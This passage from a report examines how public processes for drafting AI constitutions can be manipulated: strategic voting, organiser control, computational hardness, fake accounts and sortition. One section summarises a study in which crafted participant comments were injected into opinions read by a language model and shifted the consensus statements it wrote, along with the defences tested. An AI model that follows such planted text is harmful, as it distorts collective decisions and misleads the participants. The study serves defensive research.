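where *n* is the number of principles in the cluster, *x*ᵢ is the position of each one and *c* is the centre. A lower score is better. Bell and colleagues use it as a rough proxy for consensus, but it rewards similar wording, regardless of how many people hold the view.

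Organised groups could exploit this. Suppose 200 people ask for honesty in their own words, while three paste the same sentence about brevity. The three copies lie at the same point, so if they form their own cluster, it gets a perfect score of zero. Three could be enough, because the researchers set the maximum number of clusters by assuming that each should represent at least three statements. If two clusters express the same idea, the method keeps the tighter one, so pasted text could also displace a larger group's more varied wording. This follows from the published procedure, but nobody has reported trying it.

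Bell and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence of support, because participants never saw the principles. They call the output a candidate constitution that developers should check with the people concerned before using.

Organisers can also influence the list through technical settings, such as how similar two principles must be before the software merges them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* compares two ways of choosing from a pool of principles written by a model. One selects the principles that individually predict the most human choices. The other adds principles one at a time, choosing each to improve the whole list's predictions by majority vote. The first method tends to pick near-duplicates. The difference in accuracy was within the margin of uncertainty, so organisers have little reason to choose either list on accuracy alone.

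A model can also control which proposals people see. The Habermas Machine, a research system that writes group statements from individual opinions, drafts 16 statements at a time. Another model predicts how each group member would rank them, and a voting rule uses those predictions to pick one. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes how the members then rank four statements chosen this way. The system therefore uses predictions to eliminate 60 of 64 drafts before anyone votes, like a preliminary round in a partitioned election.

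Organisers still have good reasons to use such systems. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments found the system's statements more impartial than those of human mediators. The four finalists also went to a real vote. But a statement can seem impartial to readers who do not know which alternatives the system discarded. *Agora* (2026) mentions a related concern that using language models in Polis could concentrate too much power over how to interpret what people say.

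Organisers can give a model a smaller role. Recursive Public, a project led by the British policy institute Chatham House and the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan, used language models to group related statements by theme and display them in a diagram. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) explains that the team worried that emphasising consensus would hide the range of opinions. vTaiwan uses such statements only as a starting point for in-person discussions. This approach leaves more of the interpretation to people, but does not produce a list that a developer can train on.

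### Comments written to steer a model

If a language model reads participants' comments, a participant can write a comment to influence the model rather than to express an opinion. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats part of the text it is processing as an instruction. Limiting access does not help, because the process depends on people submitting text.

*Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) tested this using opinions on policy questions written by groups of three to six people in a British experiment with the Habermas Machine. The researchers replaced one person's opinion with a crafted text, asked a model for a consensus statement and checked whether the statement's position had changed between agreement, disagreement and ambiguity.

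With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, one crafted text was enough to change the position in roughly 26% to 39% of cases, depending on the topic. Two other small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B, were also vulnerable. In a further test using statements by Swiss election candidates, attacks still sometimes worked when more than 30 people contributed.

The researchers then combined three defences. A filter removed suspicious texts, other models reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a short list of reasons, and further training rewarded the main model for following the majority. The filter caught 99.3% of the crafted texts and flagged no genuine opinions. With only the first two defences, attacks on Llama succeeded in 1.8% to 11.8% of cases, and adding the training reduced the success rate to between 0% and 1.9%.

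Those low figures exclude cases in which the consensus statement was ambiguous, and counting those cases makes the success rate much higher. Gudiño and colleagues also expect attackers to adapt to any filter they know about. The tests used small models far behind today's best, so the success rates may not apply to a current system. The experiment also didn't involve a constitution. OpenAI's automated method and *Grounded Constitutional AI* both have models read participants' comments, so they could in principle be exposed to similar attacks, but neither project has reported one.

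The defences also give more power to the organisers' software. A filter that deletes comments acts as a moderator, and a model that shortens opinions can lose nuance or add reasons that nobody gave. Even without an attack, the defences changed the position of 1.2% to 3.7% of consensus statements. Gudiño and colleagues suggest letting participants choose between summaries of earlier opinions before a model writes the consensus statement, so that they can reject manipulated text. In a constitution process, participants could also vote on the final wording, which would expose mistakes by the organisers' models as well as attacks on them.

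## Whether computational difficulty protects the process

Almost every rule discussed so far can reward an insincere vote, a clever choice of proposals or a biased edit. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that this might not matter if finding a successful attack takes too long. A rule could then be open to manipulation in principle but safe in practice, like a cipher that nobody has the computing time to break. In 1992 they applied the idea to an organiser's control of a vote.

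Computational difficulty offers little protection for the processes AI developers have run, because most attacks on them need only simple arithmetic. It matters more for the ranking-based and proportional rules that organisers might adopt instead.

### What makes a problem hard

In the list 3, 5, 8 and 9, the numbers 5 and 9 add up to 14. No selection adds up to 15, but confirming this requires checking all 16 selections or finding a shortcut. Each number added to the list doubles the possible selections, so a list of 20 numbers has about a million and a list of 100 has more than 10^30.

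This puzzle, called subset sum, is hard to solve but easy to check, since anyone can add up a proposed answer. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which a proposed solution is easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is called NP-complete.

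Voting theorists call a rule immune to an attack if the attack can never succeed, vulnerable if it can succeed and a fast method shows when and how, and resistant if it can succeed but working out when it will is NP-hard. Approval voting with one winner, for example, is immune to an organiser who adds options to help a losing one, because new options leave the old counts unchanged. It is vulnerable to an organiser who deletes options, since she can remove every option ahead of her favourite.

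The term "resistant" sounds more reassuring than it should. Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* that NP-hardness does not necessarily provide protection.

### Which attacks are hard to compute

Some insincere votes are easy to find even when voters rank the options. Suppose three people rank four principles under the Borda count, with 3 points for first place and 0 for last. Two rank them privacy, honesty, brevity, humour. The third sincerely ranks honesty first and privacy second, so privacy wins by 8 points to 7.

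The third voter can find a better ballot by filling it one place at a time. She puts honesty first, then gives each next place to any principle that this would leave with fewer points than honesty. Privacy would have 8 points if she ranked it second and 7 if she ranked it third, so she ranks it last. Honesty then wins by 7 points to 6. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed that this method finds a successful ballot whenever one exists under the Borda count and several other rules.

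It fails for instant-runoff voting, where moving one option can change the whole order of elimination. In 2003, Conitzer and Sandholm noted in *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard* that this was the only common rule then known to be NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate, apart from one whose difficulty came entirely from its tie-breaking rule.

Manipulating votes on linked claims can also be computationally hard. Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues studied the case where a group votes on reasons and then derives its conclusions from them, in *Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Judgment Aggregation for Premise-Based Quota Rules*. The table compares these results with those for control, bundling and proposing.

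| Attack | Rule | What the attacker has to work out | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Plurality, Borda count or maximin | Whether her ballot can make her favourite win, if she knows all other ballots | Fast method | Conitzer and Sandholm |
| Strategic voting | Instant-runoff voting | The same | NP-hard | Conitzer and Sandholm |
| Strategic voting | Votes on reasons | Whether her ballot can secure every decision she cares about | NP-complete, even with three voters | Baumeister and colleagues |
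| Adding or deleting options | Plurality | Whether a given number of changes can make a chosen option win | NP-hard | Bui and colleagues |
| Adding or deleting options | Approval, one winner | The same | Adding never works; fast method for deleting | Bui and colleagues |
| Adding or deleting voters | Approval, one winner | The same | NP-hard | Bui and colleagues |
| Bundling | Majority vote on each bundle | Whether some division gets every issue passed | NP-complete | Alon and colleagues |
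| Choosing what to propose | Top-*k* approval | Her best selection, given what others submit | Fast method: submit everything | Faliszewski and colleagues |
| Choosing what to propose | Most popular first, with a limit on total cost or length | The same | NP-hard | Faliszewski and colleagues |
| Choosing what to propose | Equal Shares or Phragmén's rule, even if all items cost the same | The same | NP-hard | Faliszewski and colleagues |

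Collective Constitutional AI most resembles top-*k* approval, and attacking it requires no search. A participant can click "disagree" on a statement or submit more of her own, and an organiser can delete a statement so that the next-ranked one gets in.

The hardness of manipulating a vote on reasons also gives limited protection. The hardness proof needs only three voters, but it requires many connected claims. In the example about reporting threats, Omar has only two reasons to vote on, so he can try all four possible ballots in his head. This kind of lie gains nothing if the organisers ask only about the reasons and derive no conclusion (Baumeister, Rothe and Selker, 2017, *Strategic Behavior in Judgment Aggregation*).

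### How adding numbers becomes choosing proposals

Theorists prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for solving it would also quickly solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. Faliszewski and colleagues do this for submitting projects, using subset sum as the known problem. Their argument works equally well with words instead of money.

It builds on the 140-word contest between Ann and Ben, which has no equilibrium. Carol now joins them. To find out whether some of the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 add up to a target, set up the following contest:

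1. Carol has one statement for each number, with 150 words per unit. Her statements are therefore 450, 750, 1,200 and 1,350 words long.
2. The constitution's word limit is 150 times the target.
3. Carol also has one very long statement, exactly 140 words shorter than the limit.
4. Everyone approves of every statement. Ties go to Carol's statements before Ann's and Ben's, and her very long statement comes last among her own.

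If the target is 14, the limit is 2,100 words. Carol submits the statements of 750 and 1,350 words and fills the whole constitution. Ann and Ben get nothing no matter what they do. Nobody can gain by switching, so the contest is in equilibrium.

If the target is 15, the limit is 2,250 words, and no selection of the four statements fills it. The best selection gives Carol 2,100 words. Her very long statement gives her 2,110, so she submits it alone. This leaves exactly 140 words for Ann and Ben, whose contest has no equilibrium.

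The contest therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to detect equilibria would also be a fast way to solve subset sum. Carol's own problem is hard for the same reason, since she can fill the whole constitution exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target.

However, subset sum is hard only when the numbers are enormous, and word counts are small. A computer can go through all the submitted statements from most to least popular and record the most words Carol could have won so far for every possible number of words remaining. With 275 statements and a limit of 2,250 words, that takes about 620,000 entries, which a laptop can easily handle. If Carol knows the votes and her rivals' submissions, she can find her best selection for any constitution of readable length, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

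### Hard in the worst case, easy in most cases

When manipulating a vote is NP-hard, no known method does it quickly in every large case. But an attacker only needs a method that works on the vote in front of her. Researchers have therefore looked for reasonable voting rules that make manipulation hard in almost all cases. They have not found any, and impossibility theorems suggest that such rules are unlikely to exist.

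Bundling can be much harder in the worst case than on average. Alon and colleagues prove that finding a division into bundles that gets everything passed is NP-complete. But when opinions are random, a simple procedure almost always works if average support is at least one half, and almost nothing works if it is lower.

This guarantee for evenly divided opinions applies to very long lists. The procedure puts about 15% of the issues into groups of three, and the proof guarantees only that slightly more than 0.5% of those groups will pass. That is about one successful group per 4,000 issues, while Collective Constitutional AI had only 275 statements. For short lists, a computer can try every way of dividing the issues into bundles. With 13 issues, there are about 28 million ways.

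Equilibria in real budget votes were also easier to find than the theory suggests. Faliszewski and colleagues had imaginary proposers repeatedly switch to their best responses, and this reached an equilibrium within four rounds in all but five games. Those five all used Phragmén's rule, and the researchers found their equilibria by exhaustive search. They chose elections with at most ten projects because larger ones take so much computing, so their results do not show that equilibria would be as easy to find in a vote on hundreds of items.

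### When a near-best attack is good enough

An attacker rarely needs the best possible attack. Suppose a statement is tied with several rivals under approval voting, and an organiser wants it to win outright by disqualifying participants. She has to remove at least one supporter of each rival without removing any supporters of her favourite. Finding the smallest such group is NP-hard, but she could repeatedly disqualify whichever eligible participant supports the most rivals that are still tied. Even with 274 rivals, this never removes more than about 6.2 times as many people as necessary, and it often removes far fewer.

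Bui and colleagues prove that when an organiser manipulates approval voting by adding or deleting voters, fast methods can find a solution within a certain factor of the smallest number of changes needed. That factor grows with the logarithm of the size of the problem, and fast methods cannot do substantially better on every case unless all problems in NP have fast solutions. An organiser who disqualifies more voters than necessary mainly runs a greater risk that somebody notices.

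Other attacks are harder to approximate. Under plurality, no fast method can guarantee to come within any given factor of the smallest number of options to add, unless all problems in NP have fast solutions. The same is true of dividing the voters into two groups whose winners meet in a final, under both plurality and approval voting. For deleting options under plurality, a fast method exists, but its guarantee is much weaker than a logarithmic factor. These results still describe the worst case, and Collective Constitutional AI did not use plurality.

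Some of the difficulty disappears in a very large electorate. *Continuous Computational Social Choice* (Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues, 2026) treats voters as a continuous mass, of which an attacker can influence any fraction. Several problems that were NP-hard because the attacker had to choose whole people can then be solved quickly. These include deleting voters under the Borda count and several forms of bribery, where the attacker pays voters to change their ballots.

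Even then, bribery under the Borda count remains hard when the price of a change depends on which two options a voter swaps. Any attack under the Kemeny rule also remains hard, because even working out the winner is hard. The continuous model also suits a country with a few large blocs better than it suits a constitution process. With 1,002 participants who each vote on a different selection of statements, almost every ballot may be unique, and rounding fractions to whole people could matter a great deal.

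### What a solver can do in half an hour

Some problems appear to be even harder than NP-complete ones. Under the Kemeny rule for linked claims, an attacker has to search through possible false ballots, and even checking whether one of them works is hard. Conati, Niskanen and colleagues prove in *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation* that both difficulties also arise under four other rules that guarantee consistent decisions.

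They then wrote a program to solve such problems anyway. It proposes a false ballot that could produce the result the manipulator wants, then looks for a different result that the rule would also allow. If it finds one, the ballot fails, and the program also rules out other ballots that would fail for the same reason. They tested it on 405 cases derived from real preference data, with a limit of 30 minutes per case. In each case, one voter tried to put her favourite option first.

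| Rule | How it reaches a consistent result | Cases solved | Manipulation possible | Manipulation impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Minimises total disagreement with the voters | 89 | 61 | 28 |
| Slater | Keeps as many majority decisions as possible | 169 | 66 | 103 |
| MaxHamming | Minimises disagreement with the most dissatisfied voter | 44 | 29 | 15 |
| Young | Ignores as few voters as possible | 241 | 40 | 201 |
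| Dodgson | Changes as few individual opinions as possible | 55 | 45 | 10 |

The program solved between 11% and 60% of the cases, so for these rules the difficulty is a real obstacle. But the size of the obstacle depends on the best available algorithm. Under Young's rule, a simpler version of the program that ruled out one false ballot at a time solved only 43 cases, while the full version solved 241. The improvement came from better reasoning about the rule, with no change in the computer or the time limit.

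The results for Young's rule also suggest that computational difficulty may not be the main obstacle to manipulation. In 201 of the 241 solved cases, no false ballot would have worked. One vote often cannot change the result, however much computing power the voter has. The unsolved cases might differ, because the program can stop as soon as it finds a ballot that works but must rule out every possible ballot before reporting that none does.

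A rule that is hard to compute also creates work for the organisers, who have to announce a result. If they can only approximate the result, participants cannot easily check whether the announced constitution is the one the rule selects.

### Making a rule harder to attack on purpose

Conitzer and Sandholm tried to make manipulation harder without making the result hard to compute. They proposed a preround before the main vote, in which the organisers pair up the options and eliminate the one in each pair that fewer voters prefer. The usual rule then chooses among the remaining options.

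Plurality, the Borda count and maximin all become NP-hard to manipulate if the organisers announce the pairs before the vote. In the proof, the other voters are exactly tied on many pairs. The manipulator's ballot decides every tie, so with 20 tied pairs she has to choose among about a million sets of survivors. If the organisers draw the pairs at random after the vote, she has to calculate her chances over all possible draws, which is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem. Drawing pairs during the voting makes the problem harder still, because she has to plan for every future draw.

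In an ordinary vote, few pairs would be tied. If 275 statements formed 137 pairs and each of 1,000 other voters chose at random within every pair, only about three pairs would tie, and the manipulator would have about eight sets of survivors to compare. With real preferences, most pairs would be less evenly matched, so she would usually have even fewer sets to compare.

The preround would also remove popular statements from a constitution. If the organisers of Collective Constitutional AI had paired the 275 statements at random, about 23 pairs would have contained two of the roughly 113 that passed the cut-off, and one statement in each of those pairs would have been eliminated. The organisers would have lost about a fifth of the public's preferred statements to protect against an attack that would usually be easy anyway.

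### Small votes and cheap assistance

Hardness results describe what happens as problems grow. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang point out in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* that some early results assumed unlimited numbers of voters and candidates. Constitution processes are much smaller. Even someone with ten drafts could submit only 1,023 different combinations of them.

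Organisers have more options, but the number is manageable if they make only small edits. There are about 3.4 million ways to delete three of 275 statements. If a process used Equal Shares, an organiser could rerun the count for each possible deletion and keep the one she liked best. Deleting three statements would also be easier to defend than deleting 30.

This kind of attack used to require someone who understood the voting rule and could program. Conitzer and Sandholm foresaw in 2003 that once an expert had designed a manipulation algorithm, software agents could use copies of it on behalf of unsophisticated voters. Today an AI agent can write the program. Such help does not make the worst cases easier to compute, but it lets more people exploit the easy ones.

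Manipulation may also become less effective if many people use it. Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, give an example with 209 voters and three options, *L*, *B* and *U*. Of these voters, 104 sincerely rank the options *L*, *B*, *U*; 98 rank them *B*, *L*, *U*; and seven rank them *U*, *B*, *L*. The table shows the Borda points if voters move their favourite's main rival to last place.

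| Who votes insincerely | *L* | *B* | *U* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 306 | 307 | 14 | *B* |
| Supporters of *L* | 306 | 203 | 118 | *L* |
| Supporters of *L* and *B* | 208 | 203 | 216 | *U* |

If only the supporters of *L* have an assistant that recommends this tactic, they win. If both sides have the same assistant and it ignores what the other side will do, the voters elect the option that 202 of the 209 like least.

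### Not knowing how others will vote

Most of these results assume that the attacker knows every other vote. If a problem is hard with full information, it is at least as hard without it. But a fast method that needs all the votes is little use to someone who has not seen them. For participants, a lack of information may therefore be a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power.

Polls lower this barrier. If 85% of people agree with a statement, a random poll of 100 will typically be wrong by about 3.6 percentage points. Such a poll can't reliably show whether the statement is just above or just below an 85% cut-off, but it easily distinguishes a statement with 95% support from one with 75%, which is often all an attacker needs. In the budget votes that Faliszewski and colleagues studied, choosing which projects to submit based on a 1% sample of ballots was almost never worse than submitting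 them all.

Anthropic and OpenAI published data so that outsiders could check their work, and an attacker can use that data instead of a poll. If a developer repeated the exercise with similar participants and statements, the attacker could use the earlier votes to predict which principles were safe and which were close to the cut-off.

How much a participant needs to know depends on the attack. Free-riding and withholding a popular proposal both rely on predicting the result, and a participant who guesses wrong can lose something she wanted. She can vote to block a statement without knowing anything about the other votes, and under top-*k* approval, she loses only time if she floods the process with paraphrases and fails. Uncertainty therefore discourages free-riding and withholding more than blocking and flooding, and it does not restrain organisers who edit the list after seeing the votes.

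## Random selection, review panels and limits on proposals

Organisers can make manipulation harder without changing how they count votes, by controlling who takes part, how much each person may submit and who makes the final decision.

### Who counts as a participant

Every process needs a rule about whose views count, and participants cannot set it by voting because somebody first has to decide who may vote. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys how people can exploit this.

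Several choices about whom to include are usually defensible. Collective Constitutional AI included US adults who followed news about AI, while OpenAI's exercise included people in 19 countries who could read English. Baum points out that a designer can pick whichever defensible option favours the result she wants, then justify it on principle. Nothing suggests that either company did so, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if one had.

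Other people can influence who is counted once the rules are in place. Baum's examples include campaigns that discourage opponents from voting or tell them the wrong date. If AI systems could ever vote, somebody could create many voters by copying software. Fake accounts already have much the same effect in online processes that anyone can join.

### Open sign-up and fake accounts

One person, one vote works only if organisers can tell people apart. In the earlier example based on Collective Constitutional AI, 18 extra "disagree" votes blocked a statement that 95% of participants supported. With open sign-up, one person with 18 accounts could cast them all.

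Fake participants have overwhelmed open consultations before. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general found that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The Daily Beast reported that a 19-year-old student had submitted about 7.7 million of them using automated software and invented identities, and that a secret campaign by large broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million more.

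It can be hard to tell a fake campaign from a real one. In June 2025 a Southern California air-quality agency voted 7–5 against proposed fees on gas-powered heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint from the *Los Angeles Times*, traces the emails to CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered campaigning platform. The agency contacted about 175 senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment.

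Five replies are too few to tell how many of the emails were fake, and the agency never established whether AI wrote them. Other pressures may also have affected the vote. For example, a federal prosecutor had warned the board of a legal challenge, and about 250 people joined the meeting to argue for or against the plan.

In both cases, officials could read the comments and then decide for themselves. On a platform that ranks statements by votes, fake accounts would change the ranking directly.

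Changing the voting rule offers only limited protection. *Safe Voting* (2020) notes that research on voting rules immune to duplicate identities has mainly produced impossibility results. Requiring a large majority to include a statement helps if leaving it out is an acceptable default. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes a system of this kind in which genuine voters can still make changes when up to a third of the voters are fake.

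Simple arithmetic leads to the same limit. Let *s* be the share of votes that are fake. If all the fake voters support a statement, it needs more than (1 + *s*)/2 of all votes for organisers to be sure that most genuine voters support it too. If all the fake voters oppose it, it can get at most 1 − *s*. A single cut-off can deal with both cases only if *s* is no more than a third.

A cut-off of 85%, roughly the one in Collective Constitutional AI, therefore protects much better against unwanted additions than against blocking. Even if 70% of voters were fake, the fake voters could not add a statement that most genuine voters opposed. But if slightly more than 15% were fake, they could block every statement. They might need even fewer if the software put them in an opinion group of their own.

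Organisers can also close registration before they announce the details of a vote. *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains* (2024) describes two versions of this safeguard. Some platforms count only accounts that existed at a particular moment. Project Catalyst, part of the Cardano blockchain, makes voters register before it reveals the exact rules. Either method stops people from creating accounts for a particular vote, but not from keeping a stock of old ones.

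Identity checks are more reliable but can put people off. Online commenting has made it easier for people with disabilities, shift work or caring duties to take part, and a planner interviewed by Planning Magazine fears that intrusive checks would discourage some of them. Another expert suggests verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously. In a constitution process, an independent body could check identities so that participants could criticise the developer without giving it their names. A California bill, SB 1159, would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments, but the agencies would still have to identify which comments were AI-generated.

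### Recruited participants

Random selection makes it harder for a group to get its members onto a panel. If organisers drew 1,002 people at random from about 260 million US adults, a group would need roughly 4.7 million members to expect 18 of them in the sample.

But survey companies recruit from people who have signed up with them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prolific, which finds research participants, has about 102,000 active workers in the US. A group would need only about 1,800 members in that pool to expect 18 of them in a random sample of 1,002. Those members would also have to recognise the study when they saw it.

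Organisers have to trust the survey company too. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, announced charges against eight people over a scheme to bill $10 million for fraudulent survey data. The case involves the market research companies Op4G and Slice. Retraction Watch reports in *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) that the alleged sales of fake data lasted from 2014 to 2023, and describes a psychologist who had used Op4G for a US National Institutes of Health project. The prosecutors have since announced in *Third Man Pleads Guilty* that a third man admitted conspiracy. Collective Constitutional AI used a different company, PureSpectrum, but its organisers collected no names, so they could not easily have checked participants' identities themselves.

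Even genuine participants may let an AI answer for them. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed quality checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that such warnings overstate the threat, though one of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) found that no single check reliably caught all nine AI agents they tested.

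So far, AI use in surveys appears to be rare. Sehgal and colleagues compared ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers with records of their 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. Total AI use may be higher, because most of the 408 workers also used other AI services. Researchers paid for almost all the assisted work, including all 60 submissions where the workers' chats showed that the study had banned AI.

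Sehgal and colleagues also cite an estimate that fully automated respondents make up no more than 1% on most platforms. A sample of 1,002 would then contain at most about ten, fewer than the 18 in the blocking example, and they would be unlikely to share a target. However, about half of the assisted submissions involved fixed answers such as choices and ratings. Prolific's AI detector does not check these, so it would not check votes on principles.

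### Drawing lots among volunteers

Citizens' assemblies are groups of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who discuss a policy question. Organisers usually invite a large random sample of the population and then draw the panel from those who volunteer. Because volunteers are rarely typical, organisers set quotas for traits such as age, education or political leaning. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) studies how volunteers can exploit these quotas by lying about themselves.

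For example, suppose that 100 people volunteer for ten places, two of which are for people without a degree. Only two volunteers have no degree, so both are certain of a place. The other 98 compete for eight places, each with a chance of about 8%. If one of them falsely claims to have no degree, her chance rises to 67%. A larger pool would reduce the reward for lying. With ten times as many volunteers in the same proportions, the lie would raise her chance only from 0.8% to 9.5%.

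When organisers set quotas for several traits, many different lotteries can satisfy them. The Leximin method raises the lowest chances of selection as far as possible, but a volunteer who claims the right combination of traits can sometimes guarantee herself a place. Minimax keeps the highest chances as low as possible, but often leaves many people with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise that minimises

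max/avg + γ × avg/min,

where max, avg and min are the highest, average and lowest chances of selection, and γ sets the balance between the two aims. With γ = 1, it came close to the best possible result for both the highest and the lowest chances in most of the real datasets they tested.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead give every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. This makes the result as unpredictable as the quotas allow, so a briber has less idea whom to approach in advance. Their program could do this for 78 of 86 real selection problems.

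Organisers can also show that they did not choose the panel themselves. Baharav and Flanigan describe a method in which organisers publish an anonymised list of about 1,000 possible panels and draw one in public. Each volunteer can work out her chance of selection by counting the panels that include her.

### A simulated review panel

Organisers can let anyone submit proposals, which brings in more ideas, and have a randomly selected panel decide, which makes the decision harder to capture. During France's yellow vest protests, the country's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) held an online consultation with more than 31,000 participants. It then invited 28 citizens chosen by lot to help prepare its opinion. Fake accounts could flood the open stage of such a process but would have no vote on the panel.

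Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, simulated a similar process for an AI constitution that people keep revising. The simulation has 1,000 citizens and a panel of 50. By default, developers hold 25 seats, and citizens chosen at random hold the other 25 for the whole run of 100 rounds. In each round:

1. Twenty citizens each propose a rule.
2. Fifty citizens review existing rules and may claim that a rule is disputed.
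3. The panel considers up to 20 proposals and claims in order of arrival. A proposal enters the constitution if at least 25 members support it. If the panel upholds a claim, the constitution records a minority version of the rule.

Every rule is either harmful or harmless. Honest citizens propose a harmful rule 5% of the time, and honest panel members judge a proposal correctly 85% of the time. Attackers use one of two tactics. In a capture attack, 90% of their proposals are harmful. In a flooding attack, they propose harmful rules 5% of the time but claim that every rule they review is disputed. Attackers on the panel support harmful rules 95% of the time and reject harmless ones just as often. All developers are honest.

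Beltoft and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times for each share of attackers. A run passed if at least 90% of the rules in the constitution were harmless. The largest share of attackers at which at least 95% of runs passed was 55% for capture, 80% for flooding and 65% when half the attackers used each tactic.

The capture result follows largely from the panel's composition. If a share *b* of citizens are attackers, the expected number of votes for a harmful rule is

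25 × 0.15 + 25 × [0.15(1 − *b*) + 0.95*b*] = 7.5 + 20*b*.

At 55% attackers, this is 18.5 votes, well short of the 25 needed. At 80%, it is 23.5, so a harmful rule still fails on average, but a typical panel would admit about 31% of harmful rules by chance.

The 80% figure for flooding is less reassuring than it looks because the pass mark does not measure delay, which is the main damage. Flooders propose few harmful rules, so about 98% of the constitution would still be harmless even if the panel admitted 31% of those rules. Averaged over all shares of attackers, 40% of harmless proposals entered the constitution under flooding, compared with 67% under capture. An average of 2,737 items were still waiting at the end under flooding, compared with 444 under capture.

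Luck in drawing the panel also matters. With 60% attackers using capture, the median constitution was 98% harmless, but 27% of runs failed. A panel with the expected 15 attackers would admit about 2% of harmful rules. About 15% of draws would produce 18 or more attackers, and a panel with 18 would admit about 12% of harmful rules, enough for the run to fail. Because the same panel serves for all 100 rounds, an unlucky draw affects the whole run. If the organisers drew a new panel every round, the panels would admit about 5% of harmful rules on average, and most runs should pass.

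### How much depends on the honest half

The protection comes mainly from the seats the simulation reserves for honest developers. If developers hold a share *d* of the seats, the expected number of votes for a harmful rule is 7.5 + 40*b*(1 − *d*). The table compares this formula's predictions with the simulation's results when at least 75% of citizens were attackers, half using each tactic.

| Developers' share of seats | Expected votes for a harmful rule with 75% attackers | Attackers needed for 25 expected votes | Median share of harmless rules in the simulation |
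|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.5 | 44% | 0% |
| 25% | 30 | 58% | 0% |
| 50% | 22.5 | 88% | 58% |
| 75% | 15 | Impossible | 100% |
| 100% | 7.5 | Impossible | 100% |

The constitution collapses under heavy attack when developers hold no more than a quarter of the seats. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that giving developers 75% of the seats would reduce citizens' power. Even half the seats would give developers a great deal of power. A rule needs only 25 votes to pass, so 25 developers voting together could pass any rule. They could also block any rule that the citizen members did not support unanimously, which is close to a veto. The simulation cannot show whether this arrangement is safe, because it assumes that developers never misuse their seats.

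It also assumes that every rule has a correct answer and that honest members make mistakes independently. But people can disagree about how much a model should defer to its user without any of them being wrong. A cleverly worded harmful rule might also fool many honest members at once. If it fooled 40% of them instead of 15%, it would reach 25 expected votes when attackers made up only 36% of citizens, rather than 88%.

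The attackers are also unsophisticated. They do not coordinate, and they do not adapt to what the panel accepts. Each rule contains a single value statement, so the simulation does not test bundling a harmful idea with popular ones. It does not model splitting either. In open sign-up, attackers could reach 55% of accounts by adding about 1,220 fake accounts to 1,000 genuine ones. The fake accounts could then win seats on the panel unless organisers checked identities before the draw.

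Even without attackers, an average of 465 items are still waiting for the panel at the end, which is more than 23 rounds of work. The 20 new proposals in each round use up the panel's whole capacity, so every claim of a dispute adds to the queue. Only 77% of harmless proposals enter the constitution. A larger capacity would help, and Beltoft and colleagues say their flooding result depends on the limit they chose.

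### Limits on proposals

A cap on proposals can stop a few people from filling the queue. Suppose 990 honest participants submit one proposal each and ten attackers submit 100 each. The attackers have written about half of the proposals. If everyone may submit only one, the attackers' share falls to 1%. But if each attacker can open 100 accounts, that share returns to about half, so a cap needs reliable identity checks.

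A group can get around a cap on proposals per person by dividing ten versions of one idea among ten members. A cap also gives people with several ideas a reason to bundle them into one statement. Someone with unusual experience, such as a disabled person who knows where chatbots fail, may have several useful ideas that nobody else would propose, and a cap could keep some of them out.

Collective Constitutional AI set no cap on proposals in its published procedure, but made participants vote on 30 statements before they could propose one. A program can easily cast these votes, which then affect the scores. A hundred fake accounts would add 3,000 votes, about 8% of the number participants cast in the whole exercise.

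Organisers can also require more justification for proposals or complaints. Beltoft and colleagues recommend a process in which anyone who claims that a rule is disputed has to show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, divides identifiable groups and concerns values rather than facts. This would make flooding the process with claims more work, but somebody would still have to read them. It would also favour people who are good at making a case.

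### Showing statements at random

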